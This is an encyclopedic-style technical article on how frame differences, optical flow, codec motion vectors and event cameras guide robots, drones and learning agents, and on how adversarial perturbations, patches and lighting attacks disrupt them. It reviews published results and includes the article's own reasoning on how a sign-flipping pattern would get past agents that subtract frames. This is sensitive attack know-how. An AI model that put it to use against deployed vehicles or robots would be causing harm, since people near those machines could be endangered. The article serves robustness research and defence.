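# Adversarial Robustness of Motion-Based Perception in Robots, Drones and Vehicles

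## How change between frames becomes a signal, and how it can be attacked

Motion-based perception uses changes in a camera's view, rather than the content of any single picture, to guide a moving machine. A drone can slow down because the ground below it streams past too fast. A car can brake because the image of the vehicle ahead is growing, an effect vision researchers call looming. Roboticists have used such signals for tasks including tracking, navigation, obstacle avoidance and catching objects (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2019, *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects*). Adversarial robustness, in this setting, is the machine's ability to keep working when somebody has chosen its input to make it fail.

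A program detects motion by comparing camera images taken perhaps a thirtieth of a second apart. The comparison removes whatever stays constant, so the colour of a wall hardly matters. It also picks up changes caused by a flickering lamp, an adjustment in the camera's exposure, or egomotion, the camera's own movement, which changes the image even when the scene is still.

### The frame difference and the brightness constancy equation

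A grey-scale image holds one number per pixel, usually a whole number of grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Write I(x, y, t) for the level at column x and row y in the frame taken at time t. The cheapest measure of change is the frame difference, the pixel-by-pixel subtraction of the previous image from the current one:

D = I(t) − I(t−1)

D is positive where the image became brighter, negative where it became darker and zero where nothing changed. It contains no velocities. To get from D to motion one has to assume something about the scene, and the usual assumption is brightness constancy: a point in the scene keeps its brightness from one frame to the next. If the point moves u pixels to the right and v pixels down between two frames, then

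I(x + u, y + v, t + 1) = I(x, y, t)

For a small movement, a first-order Taylor expansion turns the left side into I + I_x u + I_y v + I_t. Here I_x and I_y are the slopes of the brightness across the image, in grey levels per pixel, and I_t is the rate at which the brightness changes over time at a fixed pixel. Subtracting I from both sides leaves the brightness constancy equation, which Horn and Schunck (1981) made the starting point for computing motion from images:

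I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0

The frame difference D is a discrete approximation of I_t, so D ≈ −(I_x u + I_y v). This is the slope of the brightness multiplied by the speed across that slope, with the sign reversed, so D depends on both contrast and speed. An edge with a slope of 20 levels per pixel that moves half a pixel changes a pixel by 10 levels, and so does a faint edge of 5 levels per pixel that moves two pixels. A blank wall gives D = 0 at any speed. The expansion holds only for movements that are small compared with the width of the edge, because D is limited by the total brightness change across the edge. If a ramp of 20 levels per pixel is four pixels wide, its brightness changes by 80 levels in total, so D cannot exceed 80 at any pixel. Once D reaches that limit, a faster edge changes more pixels, but none by more than 80 levels.

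Dividing D by the slope would remove the contrast, but at an edge it recovers only part of the motion. Take a vertical edge, where I_y is zero. The equation reduces to I_x u + I_t = 0, and with I_x = 20 and I_t = −10 it gives u = 0.5. The vertical motion v has dropped out and could be anything. An edge of any orientation leaves one component of the motion undetermined in the same way, because the equation is one condition on two unknowns. Its solutions form a straight line on a plot of u against v, and Horn and Schunck point out that only the component of motion in the direction of the brightness gradient is fixed. This is called the aperture problem, because through a small window only the part of an edge's motion perpendicular to the edge can be measured. Lecture notes from UMass give the example of a barber's pole, whose stripes seem to climb as its surface turns sideways.

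Horn and Schunck got around this problem by also assuming that velocity varies smoothly almost everywhere in the image, so the missing component of motion at an ambiguous edge can be inferred from neighbouring points. Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade, in a method from the same period that trackers still use, assumed instead that all the pixels in a small window share one motion. This gives dozens of equations for two unknowns, which a least-squares fit can solve if the window contains brightness slopes in more than one direction, as it does at a corner. A window containing only a straight edge or clear sky doesn't meet this condition, and enlarging it until it includes a corner risks mixing objects that move differently.

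None of this helps when brightness constancy itself is false. Slides from the University of Maryland give two counterexamples. A smooth sphere rotating under constant light moves without changing any pixels. When a lamp moves around a stationary sphere, the shading changes and the pixels look as if something had moved. The equation describes patterns of brightness, which don't always follow the objects. An adversary who can brighten or darken a surface between frames can therefore create false motion without moving anything. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack on this assumption and reports that it disrupted motion estimates under a range of lighting conditions.

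### Optical flow, motion vectors and events

Optical flow is an estimate, for each pixel, of how far and in what direction the image content moved between two frames. Horn and Schunck's method computes it from the equation above, while most current systems use neural networks that take in both frames and output the whole flow field. Flow keeps direction and speed, in pixels per frame, and discards brightness, so it can distinguish the faint fast edge from the strong slow edge. The usual measure of accuracy is the end-point error, the distance in pixels between an estimated vector and a reference vector, averaged over the image. Representing motion this way has two weaknesses. First, a dense flow field has a vector for every pixel, even on a blank wall, where the vector is a guess based on the surroundings and is not marked as one. Second, flow alone does not give speed in metres per second,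 because a near object that moves slowly and a distant one that moves fast can produce the same flow, and egomotion adds to both. Drones that steer by flow rely on a formula that relates it to the camera's rotation and translation.

Video compression provides a rougher estimate of motion with little extra computation. To save space, a codec such as H.264 does not store most frames in full. It divides each frame into blocks, finds a similar region in an earlier frame for each block, and stores the displacement as a motion vector. It stores the remaining difference between the block and that region as the residual. *See Without Decoding* (2026), a paper on tracking objects in compressed video, points out that a motion vector needs only two numbers for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The residual takes considerably more space. For a block with zero displacement, the residual is the frame difference,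 measured against the decoder's copy of the earlier frame. For a moving block, it is the difference left after the shift. Robot designers have begun to use motion as an input in its own right. For example, *HiF-VLA* (2025) feeds a compressed history of motion to a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions.

An encoder looks for the match that compresses best, which may not be the true one. In *VOCA*, Hilscher, de Mayo and colleagues (2026) used H.264 motion vectors to help a visual odometry system, which works out a camera's path from its images. Among successful tracks, they found that most vectors were within one or two pixels of the tracker's final position. They also warn that the vectors can stray far from the real motion in areas with little texture, in repetitive patterns and under strong motion blur, and they use them only as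 a starting guess. I-frames have no motion vectors because the encoder stores them without reference to any other frame. They tend to fall where the scene has just changed a great deal, which is when the signal would be most useful to a moving machine.

Zouein, Vibhoothi and Kokaram (2025), in *AV1 Motion Vector Fidelity and Application for Efficient Optical Flow*, measured how far encoders' motion vectors are from the true flow. They encoded 37 sequences from a computer-animated film, for which the rendering software supplies the exact flow, with several configurations of the newer codecs AV1 and HEVC. The overall median end-point error was small, between 0.34 and 0.44 pixels. The mean was between 1.58 and 2.02 pixels because a minority of vectors was badly wrong, and fast motion accounts for much of that minority. Where the image moved by 40 pixels or more between frames, the median error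 was 46 to 53 pixels, about as large as the motion itself. Encoders choose vectors that predict frames well, which explains how the vectors can differ so much from the true motion. When the researchers predicted frames by shifting image content along the vectors, the HEVC vectors gave a lower median squared error (12.78) than the true flow did (16.50).

An event camera does not record frames. Each pixel works independently and stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last event. When the current value differs from the stored one by a set amount C, the pixel sends a new event containing its position, the time to the microsecond, and a sign for brighter or darker. *Event-based Vision*, a survey by Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), gives typical thresholds as changes of 10% to 50% in illumination. The same expansion as before shows that an edge moving with velocity **v** for a short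 time Δt changes the log brightness L by about −∇L · **v** Δt, where ∇L is the slope of L across the image. Event cameras therefore also have the aperture problem, since the event rate is highest when motion is perpendicular to an edge and zero when it is parallel.

An event camera preserves timing and works across a wide range of light levels (140 decibels, by the survey's figures, against 60 for a standard camera). It discards absolute brightness, and when the camera is at rest, a static scene under steady light produces no events except noise. The logarithm also removes the overall level of steady lighting, since the light that reaches a pixel is illumination times surface reflectance, and a constant factor becomes a constant offset. It does not remove changes in illumination. Adding up the signs of the events at each pixel over a short interval, as *Event-based Background-Oriented Schlieren*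 (2023) does to image air currents, produces a difference image in log brightness, so much of the reasoning about D carries over. Attackers who can insert, delete or retime individual events also have options that no frame camera offers. Models of the fly's visual system use another scheme, a detector that correlates the signal at one point with the delayed signal of its neighbour.

### The same pixel under motion, light, noise and attack

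How much of D is motion, in practice? Plausible numbers for an 8-bit camera help more here than a general statement.

| What happens between two frames | Effect on D, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| An edge with a slope of 20 levels per pixel moves half a pixel | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| Exposure rises by 5% at a still pixel of value 120 | 120 × 0.05 = 6 |
| Independent noise of standard deviation 3 in each frame | standard deviation √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 |
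| An identical perturbation of up to 4 levels in both frames | 0 |
| A perturbation of up to 4 levels whose sign flips between frames | up to 8 |

Subtraction increases noise because the two frames' errors are independent, so their variances add. The moving edge changes D by ten levels, only about 2.4 standard deviations of this noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 1.8% of still pixels will also differ by ten levels or more, producing more than 5,000 false alarms per frame in a 640 by 480 image. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces these false alarms fairly well. Averaging over a block of nine lowers the standard deviation of the noise in D to 1.4 levels and largely preserves the ten-level change along a straight edge.

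Averaging does not remove a change in exposure, because the change shifts the whole image in the same direction. The shift is proportional to brightness, so a 5% rise in exposure changes a still pixel of value 200 by 10 levels and makes it look like the moving edge. A change in exposure can also hide motion. If the edge darkens a pixel from 120 to 110 while the exposure rises by 5%, the pixel ends at 115.5, and D is −4.5 instead of −10. Normalising helps. The tracker that Hilscher and colleagues build on divides each image patch by its mean brightness before comparing patches, which cancels a uniform change of gain. An event camera with a threshold of 12% would not respond to a single 5% rise in the light, but three rises in a row would trigger it, because each pixel compares the current brightness with the brightness at its last event, not with the last frame.

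The rows on perturbations follow from one line of algebra. Add a pattern p(t) to every frame, and the frame difference becomes

D′ = D + p(t) − p(t−1)

If the pattern is the same in both frames, it cancels and D′ = D, whatever the pattern looks like. If it flips between +4 and −4, the difference changes by 8, nearly as much as the edge itself. An agent that sees only D is therefore completely protected against a constant additive pattern, but a limit of 4 levels per frame allows a change of up to 8 in its input.

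The cancellation depends on two conditions. First, the pattern has to stay fixed in pixel coordinates. A constant offset on the sensor does this, but a poster on a wall shifts in the image as soon as the camera moves. If the pattern consists of one-pixel stripes of +4 and −4, and egomotion shifts the image by one pixel, every stripe lands where its opposite was. The pattern then contributes the full 8 levels to D, even though it never changed in the world. Second, no pixel can clip at the end of its range. A pixel that goes from 253 to 243 has a frame difference of −10. If 4 is added to both frames, the camera records 255 and 247, because 255 is its maximum, and the difference becomes −8. Real dirt and stickers also do not add a constant. A smear on the lens that blocks a fifth of the light shrinks D by a fifth, and an opaque sticker sets D to zero over the area it covers, which hides any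 pedestrian behind it.

Subtraction removes constant appearance but exposes the agent to whatever varies in time. How much this helps depends on what else the agent sees. In the best-known use of D in a learning agent, Amiranashvili and colleagues trained networks on D stacked with the current image, so a constant pattern that vanishes from D is still visible to the network in the image.

A pattern that is identical in both frames need not cancel in an optical flow network, which also compares two frames but runs each through many nonlinear steps. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, pasted the same small patch at the same place in both frames, so that its true motion was zero. On the network FlowNetC, a patch covering 0.53% of the image altered the flow in about half of it. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack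 for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, compared using a separate perturbation for each frame with using one shared by both. They perturbed street scenes by 0.5% of the colour range on average, a little over one grey level, to try to make the network RAFT output no motion at all. The remaining flow averaged 3.76 pixels with separate perturbations and 5.35 with a shared one, against 32.37 in a run where the optimisation failed to move from its starting point. Sharing the perturbation therefore made the attack only slightly less effective on RAFT, and on another network, PWC-Net, it made the attack more effective. A shared pattern cancels in D, but Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that in a flow network it might add static structure that the network takes as evidence of standing still.

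### Corruptions, attacks and tests

A *common corruption* is a degradation, such as noise, blur, fog, flicker or compression, that no one has optimised to cause failure. Hilscher and colleagues show that H.264 compression blurs fine detail, flattens the contrast of a thin net and leaves jagged edges, all of which violate brightness constancy. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to the input optimised to make a system fail, usually under a limit on its size, such as the 4 grey levels above. A system can tolerate random noise of some strength and still fail under a much weaker adversarial pattern, because random noise almost never points in the worst direction, which an optimiser searches for. An *adversarial patch* is a perturbation confined to one region, where it may be strongly visible.

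In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can use its gradients to compute which change to each pixel does the most harm. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks this access and may, for instance, optimise a pattern on one model and hope that it transfers to another. White-box results better describe the worst case, but black-box results are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial drone. A *defence-aware attack* is optimised against the system with its defence in place. A defence tested only against attacks designed before it existed has not been seriously tested. Digital attacks change the stored pixel values, while physical attacks change the scene in front of the lens. A physical attack has to work despite the effects of the optics, the exposure control and the changing viewpoint, and against a motion signal it must do so over at least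 two frames.

Experiments also differ in whether the system's output affects what it sees next. In an *open-loop test* it does not, because the input is a fixed recording or rendering. Such a test can reveal errors in the estimated motion, measured in pixels of end-point error, or wrong decisions, such as steering left where the road goes right. In a *closed-loop test* the agent's actions determine what it sees next, and the result is a crash, a missed catch or a completed flight. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, holds that errors in perception propagate and amplify on their way to the actions, but this does not always happen. A few hundred wrong vectors may have little effect on a controller that averages the flow over half the image, and an agent that sees its mistake in the next frame may correct it.

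An agent that acts on motion affects its own input more directly than one that classifies pictures. Its movement produces much of the change it measures, so a wrong turn directly alters the next frame difference, and the error can shrink or compound. The timing of an error also matters. In one of the simulated tasks of Amiranashvili and colleagues, a robot arm has to catch a falling ball but is too slow to catch up with one it has missed, so one bad estimate at the wrong moment makes it fail, however good the later estimates are.

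## Difference images as input to reinforcement learning agents

Amiranashvili and colleagues compared ways of giving a learning agent information about motion, using a robot arm that has to catch a falling ball. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to collect more reward. A single picture of a ball in mid-air does not show where the ball is going, so designers usually feed the agent's network several recent frames at once, called a frame stack, and the network has to learn to extract the motion from them. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives four stacked frames as the current default for Atari games, a standard benchmark.

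### Six inputs and four moving targets

The study compared agents that received:

- the current image alone
- a stack of the current and the previous image
- the current image and the difference image
- the current image, processed by a network with an LSTM layer, which carries a memory from one time step to the next
- the current image and a mask marking the moving object
- the current image and the optical flow

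All the agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far any one update can change the policy. They trained for 20 million time steps on images of 84 by 84 pixels. Standard flow networks were too slow for this much training, so the researchers built a small one, TinyFlowNet, which processes 1,800 image pairs a second on one graphics card. They first trained it to imitate a much larger network, using 20,000 image pairs from each environment. For the tasks with moving objects, they kept the arm still while collecting those pairs so that the training would focus on the objects. The flow agent therefore started with a network already trained to detect motion, while the agents given an image stack or a difference image had to learn about motion from rewards.

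The four main tasks take place in a physics simulator, and each agent also receives the state of its arm as a list of numbers. The paper plots the scores as training curves and compares the agents in words, without a table of values. In 2D Catcher, a two-link arm must touch a ball that falls from the top of the screen and bounces off the side walls. The flow agent did best, followed by the difference agent, which clearly beat the stack and the LSTM. Those two hardly improved on a single image. In 2D Chaser, the ball bounces off all four borders and the arm has to stay on it, and the difference agent nearly matched the flow agent.

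The 3D tasks use a three-link arm and two camera views at right angles. In 3D Catcher, balls fly past on parabolic paths. The agents that used a single image, a stack of images or an LSTM could not solve the task, and the mask agent came second to the flow agent. In 3D KeepUp, the arm has to keep bouncing a ball on a square pad. The same three agents failed, but the difference agent matched the flow agent. According to the paper's conclusion, the difference agent could not solve every task with moving objects; by elimination, the exception seems to be 3D Catcher.

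The researchers also varied the ball's speed in 2D Catcher. At slower speeds, the other agents' performance was closer to the flow agent's, as one would expect if flow helps mainly by letting the agent predict where the ball will be.

### Why subtraction beat the stack

The difference image contains nothing that the stack lacks. Write a and b for the weights that a network's first layer gives to the current image and to the difference D at some pixel. Then

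a I(t) + b D = (a + b) I(t) − b I(t−1)

so a network with the stack can compute exactly the same thing by choosing the weights a + b and −b. Amiranashvili and colleagues believe that the stack agents failed to learn this simple subtraction because the optimisation of the network is complex and unstable. This is a conjecture, and they ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

A toy calculation makes it plausible that an agent learns from changes between frames faster when it receives a difference image than when it receives only stacked frames. Suppose that successive values of a pixel have a correlation of 0.99 and a variance of 1. In a stack of two frames, the component that the frames share then has a variance of 1.99, and the component in which they differ has a variance of 0.01. Plain gradient descent on a linear model learns along each component at a speed proportional to its variance,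 so it would learn from the change 199 times more slowly than from the shared content. If the inputs are instead the current frame I(t) and the difference image D, the ratio falls to about 50. A deep network trained by PPO behaves less simply than this linear model.

Better evidence comes from an experiment without images. In *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control simulated bodies in five movement tasks without giving them the joint velocities. One agent received the last four sets of joint positions. Another received the current positions and the three differences between successive sets, which contain the same information. The agent with the differences did significantly better on most tasks. There were only three training runs per agent, but the result suggests that the form of the input matters even without images.

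Flare, a system by Shang and colleagues, passes each image frame through an encoder, a network that compresses it to a short list of numbers, and then subtracts these lists instead of the raw pixels. On two tasks, agents given pixel differences did better than agents given a stack of frames, but learned more slowly and less stably than agents using Flare. After a million steps, Flare scored higher than the frame stack at making a four-legged body walk (488 against 322, with standard deviations above 200 for both), but lower at making a two-legged body run (556 against 628).

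In *Temporal Shift Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas, Wongpiromsarn and Jannesari (2021) got more mixed results with their own implementation of Flare. It collected far more reward than a stack on the Atari game Asterix (33,497 against 20,702), about the same on Riverraid, and less on Freeway. On Pong its final score was far below zero, while the stack agent's was above zero. The Pong result may be due to a faulty implementation, since Thomas and colleagues wrote it themselves and were testing a rival method. Even so, it is a reason for caution about Amiranashvili and colleagues' advice to make the difference image the default in dynamic environments. Amiranashvili and colleagues also expected the difference image to lose its advantage over the stack under large displacements or egomotion, which is a serious limitation for a drone or a car.

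### Changes of appearance that the study left out

All of these comparisons concern how well an agent learns. Amiranashvili and colleagues did not change the lighting or move the camera after training, and they did not test the agents against an adversary. Their closest test was a version of 2D Chaser that picked one of four backgrounds at random for each episode. Adding the difference image improved the performance of a larger network there, but the agent met all four backgrounds during training, so the result does not show how it would perform on a new one.

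Robustness tests for visual agents have since broadened. *VIGOR* (2026) uses seven kinds of distraction, including new colours for the agent's body and the background, natural video behind the agent, a displaced camera focus, and changes in the position and colour of the light. Repainting a static background would leave D at zero wherever nothing moves and change only the contrast around moving things, but a background video would add false motion throughout D. However, the agents in the 2018 study also received the current image, so a repainted background would still have changed their input.

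### One perturbation on every frame

In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023) added one constant perturbation to every observation of a navigation agent that sees ordinary images. The agent has to reach a given point within 500 actions in Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes. They attacked publicly released agents trained with PPO, some with a colour camera and others with a depth sensor, which measures distances. The attack is white-box because it uses the gradients of the agent's policy.

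The usual way to find such a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is to record what the agent sees on undisturbed runs and look for one pattern that makes its preferred action less likely across all those images. Ying and colleagues object that this treats the images as independent. An agent that has taken a wrong turn sees places that the undisturbed runs never visited, and some decisions matter more than others. They therefore derived the effect of the perturbation p on the total reward J that the agent can expect:

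∇J ∝ E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s + p) ]

Here π(a | s + p) is the probability that the agent chooses action a when given the perturbed image s + p, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from then on, with the perturbation still in place. E is the average over the situations the disturbed agent encounters. The attacker lowers J by changing p to make the most valuable actions less likely. One version of the attack, Reward UAP, estimates Q from the rewards. Another, Trajectory UAP, requires only a record of whether the agent reached its goal.

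The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal, when each attack had five recorded runs to learn from.

| Sensor and scenes | No attack | Standard UAP | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Habitat-test | 52% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Colour, Gibson | 83% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Colour, Matterport3D | 51% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Depth, Habitat-test | 93% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
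| Depth, Gibson | 92% | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| Depth, Matterport3D | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

These are severe closed-loop failures. Taking the sequence of decisions into account made a large difference for the depth agent in the Gibson scenes, but almost none in several other cases, where the standard attack had already caused most of the drop in performance. More data made Reward UAP more effective. With 15 recorded runs, it cut the depth agent's success rate on Habitat-test to 16%, while the rate under the standard attack stayed at 49%.

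Two omissions make the results hard to interpret. The paper does not test random noise of the same strength, so readers cannot tell how much of the damage comes from optimising the pattern. It also limits the perturbation to a root-mean-square size of 0.5 for colour images and 0.03 for depth without stating the scale of the pixel values. A change of 0.5 would be invisible if the values ran from 0 to 255, but would overwhelm the image if they ran from 0 to 1. Ying and colleagues mention a patch stuck to the sensor as a practical way to apply a universal perturbation, but they ran all their experiments in simulation.

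### What would reach an agent that sees differences

Ying and colleagues did not attack an agent with difference inputs, so the following is inference. An agent that saw only D would receive none of their perturbation, as long as no pixel clips. The first step of an episode could be an exception, because the agent would receive the whole perturbation if the software subtracts a black frame in place of the missing earlier one.

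Some reinforcement learning agents take difference images as input, at least in games. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a Pong player whose only input is the difference between successive frames. This subtraction would remove an attacker's constant pattern, but it also removes a paddle at rest. A navigation agent built this way would see nothing while standing still, and every turn would change the difference image almost everywhere. It might be immune to the constant pattern but much worse at finding its way.

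The attacker could also switch to a pattern that flips its sign between frames, which would double when one frame is subtracted from the next. Ying and colleagues chose a constant pattern because they consider it impractical to break into a system and compute new noise at every step. Alternating between two patterns prepared in advance would be easier than that, but the attacker would still need to control the timing. Subtraction therefore makes the attack harder, but still possible, against an agent that sees only differences.

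An agent that sees the current image and the difference gets no such protection. With the weights from before, its first layer computes

a (I(t) + p) + b D

so the pattern contributes a p. A stack agent that computes the same function has the weights a + b and −b, which add up to a, and the pattern again contributes a p. Two agents that have learned the same function are therefore equally vulnerable to a constant pattern, whichever of the two inputs they use. The difference image could still help indirectly, if training with it led the network to rely less on the current image (a smaller a), but neither study measured this.

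Subtracting after an encoder, as Flare does, weakens the cancellation too, because the encoder is nonlinear, like an optical flow network.

*Goal-Conditioned End-to-End Visuomotor Control for Versatile Skill Primitives* (Groth, Hung and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to a robustness test of differences in visual control. In it, a simulated robot arm moves objects to match a target picture. The arm's controller receives recent motion as a "dynamic image", a weighted sum of the last four frames. The weights are about −2.42, 0.58, 1.08 and 0.75 from oldest to newest and add up to zero, so a constant pattern cancels as it does in D. A second dynamic image is half the difference between the current view and the target picture, so a pattern on the live camera would cancel only if the stored target picture also contained it.

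In pushing and pick-and-place tasks, controllers with dynamic images did significantly better than a version that used only colour images. Groth and colleagues also tested their controller on cluttered tables, with unfamiliar objects and in front of a background that cycled through rainbow colours, and report that it generalised to these conditions. The cycling background is the hardest of these for a difference signal because it changes constantly. But the full controller also receives the current image, so its success cannot be credited to the dynamic images alone, and nobody optimised the distractions to make it fail.

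Vemprala, Mian and Kapoor (2021), in *Representation Learning for Event-based Visuomotor Policies*, trained PPO agents to fly simulated drones around obstacles using events generated from differences between the logarithms of successive images. They report that these agents were more robust than agents that received the events summed into an image. Both kinds of agent use changes in brightness, so the study compares ways of encoding a difference signal and does not show whether such a signal is more robust than ordinary images.

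## Motion inputs in robot manipulation policies

A single image does not show whether a drawer is opening or closing, or whether a robot arm has already pressed a button that springs back. Most vision-language-action models nevertheless choose the robot's actions from only the current camera image and a verbal instruction. *HiF-VLA* supplies the missing history as codec motion vectors instead of a stack of past frames, because processing many near-identical images takes time and can hide the few changes that matter.

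The success rates below all come from closed-loop runs, most of them in simulators.

### From video blocks to robot actions

HiF-VLA builds on OpenVLA-OFT, which takes in the current image and the instruction and outputs a short series of actions (eight in HiF-VLA). An MPEG-4 encoder computes one motion vector for each block of 16 × 16 pixels in the recent frames. The policy receives the current frame as an image and the past frames only as motion vectors. A block of colour pixels takes 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers and a vector takes two, so this history is 384 times smaller than the frames. The history covers eight steps by default.

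A small network merges neighbouring vectors in space and time and condenses them into a summary h. Meanwhile, the vision-language part of the model turns the current image and the instruction into two sets of features. One set describes the coming actions, and the other describes the motion vectors that the camera should record while the robot carries them out. A final module refines both sets together. The past enters only at this point, through an operation called adaptive layer normalisation:

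AdaLN(z; h) = γ(h) · (z − μ) / σ + β(h)

Here z is a set of features from the present image, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network computes the scale γ and the offset β from the summary of past motion and uses them to adjust these features. Success rates were lower when the researchers instead fed the vectors directly into the vision-language model. They suspect that the extra input disturbs the links between images and words that the model learned in pretraining.

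The training loss is the average error in the actions plus 0.01 times the average error in the predicted motion vectors.

On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step household tasks, HiF-VLA succeeded in 94.4% of 500 trials with one external camera, compared with 91.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. The difference is small but probably real, at about two standard errors. The largest reported gain was on a real arm that had to press three buttons in a given order. OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of only 17.4%, probably because a pressed button looks almost the same as an unpressed one, and HiF-VLA did far better. The HiF-VLA failures shown in the paper came from misjudged positions, heights and depths.

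### Joint states and optical flow in place of motion vectors

The researchers took the design apart on LIBERO-Long, with a history of four frames and one external camera.

| What the policy receives or predicts | Success | Time to produce a series of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 91.0% | 72.9 ms |
| Current image and four past frames | 90.4% | 229.5 ms |
| Current image and past motion vectors | 92.2% | 117.7 ms |
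| Current image, with prediction of future motion | 92.2% | 82.7 ms |
| Past motion vectors and prediction of future motion | 93.2% | 121.6 ms |

Stacking frames tripled the computing time and did not help. The full system is much faster than stacking frames, but it takes two-thirds longer than the plain model, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "negligible additional inference latency". Predicting future motion helped as much as receiving past motion and added only 10 ms.

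The researchers tested whether the motion vectors mostly show the arm's own movement, which the robot can already measure at its joints. They replaced the vectors with joint states, both as the history and as the prediction target. Success fell from 94.4% to 92.0% with the default eight-step history. If each version again ran 500 trials, the difference is 12 trials, or about one and a half standard errors. This is weak evidence for their explanation that the vectors also capture what happens to the objects, such as a drawer sliding shut.

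Replacing the motion vectors with optical flow from the RAFT network barely changed the success rate (94.2% against 94.4%, equivalent to one trial in 500) but made the policy slower. With a four-frame history, the flow version took 186.8 ms and the motion-vector version took 121.6 ms, and the gap widened with longer histories.

This near-tie is a little surprising, since Zouein and colleagues found that codec vectors can be badly wrong when the image moves fast. The image usually moves slowly when an arm works at a table, which may be why codec vectors, which take less computation, were good enough. The comparison used clean simulated video, so it does not show which signal would work better in poor light or under attack. The researchers warn that their motion representation depends on accurate estimates and may be sensitive to noise in highly dynamic scenes.

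### Motion as a training target

A policy can also learn from motion without measuring it at run time. In *Evo-World*, Zhong, Du and colleagues (2026) computed RAFT flow between each frame of their training videos and the frame 15 steps later. They drew the flow as a colour picture, with hue showing direction and paler colours showing weaker motion, and used an image encoder to turn it into a list of numbers. A branch of the policy learned to predict these numbers from the current image and the instruction.

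Once trained, the policy runs no flow estimator and needs no earlier frames, but its motion prediction still affects the robot's actions. The policy uses the prediction and an encoding of the current image to rescale and shift its other features, and a limit keeps both adjustments small (at most 10% for the scale). Zhong and colleagues describe a design by Yu Fang and colleagues (2025) that removes the motion-predicting branch entirely after training.

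Evo-World reached an average success rate of 91.1% on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks. A version that learned to predict an encoding of the future camera image reached 84.3%, and a version with no prediction reached 80.6%. The comparison with the image-predicting version is more informative, because the results for the version without prediction may not come from a new experiment. They are identical, at every difficulty level, to those the paper lists for Evo-1, an earlier and slightly smaller model from the same group. The paper also describes 91.1% as the highest result recorded for the full model, so the gap may be overstated. Still, replacing the predicted motion and image encoding with noise lowered success to 81.0%, so the policy does use them.

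Evo-World learned about motion but remained sensitive to appearance. Its success rate on RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, fell from 67.1% in clean scenes to 16.5% in randomised ones. Evo-1's success rate fell from 65.7% to 12.5%.

### Dim light and new backgrounds

*Video2Act* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Its policy takes the internal features of a large video-generation network and passes them through two filters. The first, a Sobel filter, extracts edges by comparing the values on either side of each point within a frame, so its output contains no information about motion. The second uses a Fourier transform to split a sequence of 16 frames into slow and fast changes at each location, then discards the slow ones and rebuilds the sequence from the rest. This keeps the part of the features that varies over time, so the second filter is similar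 to frame differencing but spans more frames.

A real two-armed robot then had to pass a cucumber from one hand to the other at four light levels. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Features | 1,800 lux | 1,300 lux | 800 lux | 300 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Edge filter | 90 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Edge filter and temporal filter | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

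The edge filter alone gave little protection. Adding the temporal filter made no difference in the brightest light but raised success by 30 points at the two lowest light levels. This would be expected if dimming degrades the change signal less than the other features.

The difference in this test could be due to chance. Jia and colleagues do not give the number of trials, but they ran ten per task in their main experiments on the real robot, and every figure in the table is a multiple of ten, so ten is a reasonable guess. The comparison at 300 lux would then be seven successes against four, and a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Over all four light levels, the count would be 32 successes against 25, out of 40 each, a difference of only 1.7 standard errors.

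Even if the gain is real, it may not come from motion. The paper has no lighting test with the temporal filter alone. The temporal branch also gives the policy a much longer history than the edge branch, 16 frames instead of two. Cutting that history to eight frames lowered average success in simulation from 54.6% to 48.7%, so its length matters. A fair test would have added the same 16 frames without the filter, to see whether the filtering or the extra frames produced the gain.

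In simulation, random lighting changes reduced Video2Act's average success from 54.1% to 43.0%, and random backgrounds reduced it to 32.7%. Under the same changes, π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, fell from 42.8% to 19.7% and 17.7%, respectively. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to Video2Act's two filters. However, the two models have different visual networks and training, and they did not run Video2Act without its filters in this test.

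Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaMP*, did make that kind of comparison. Their policy predicts 3D scene flow, which adds a change in depth to the two image directions of ordinary flow. A separate network, trained on 1.6 million examples, predicts how a grid of 400 points will move over the next 32 steps. The network starts from random noise and needs ten refinement steps to finish a prediction, but the policy runs only one and uses the network's internal features at that point. The motion is forecast from the current image and the instruction, as in Evo-World, and the robot measures no flow while it works.

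They trained the policy on ordinary scenes and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes one aspect of the scene at a time.

| What changes | With motion forecast | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 64.5% | 46.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| Image noise | 76.9% | 69.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 88.2% | 82.5% |
| Layout of objects | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Background | 97.4% | 95.4% |
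| Light | 95.3% | 95.3% |

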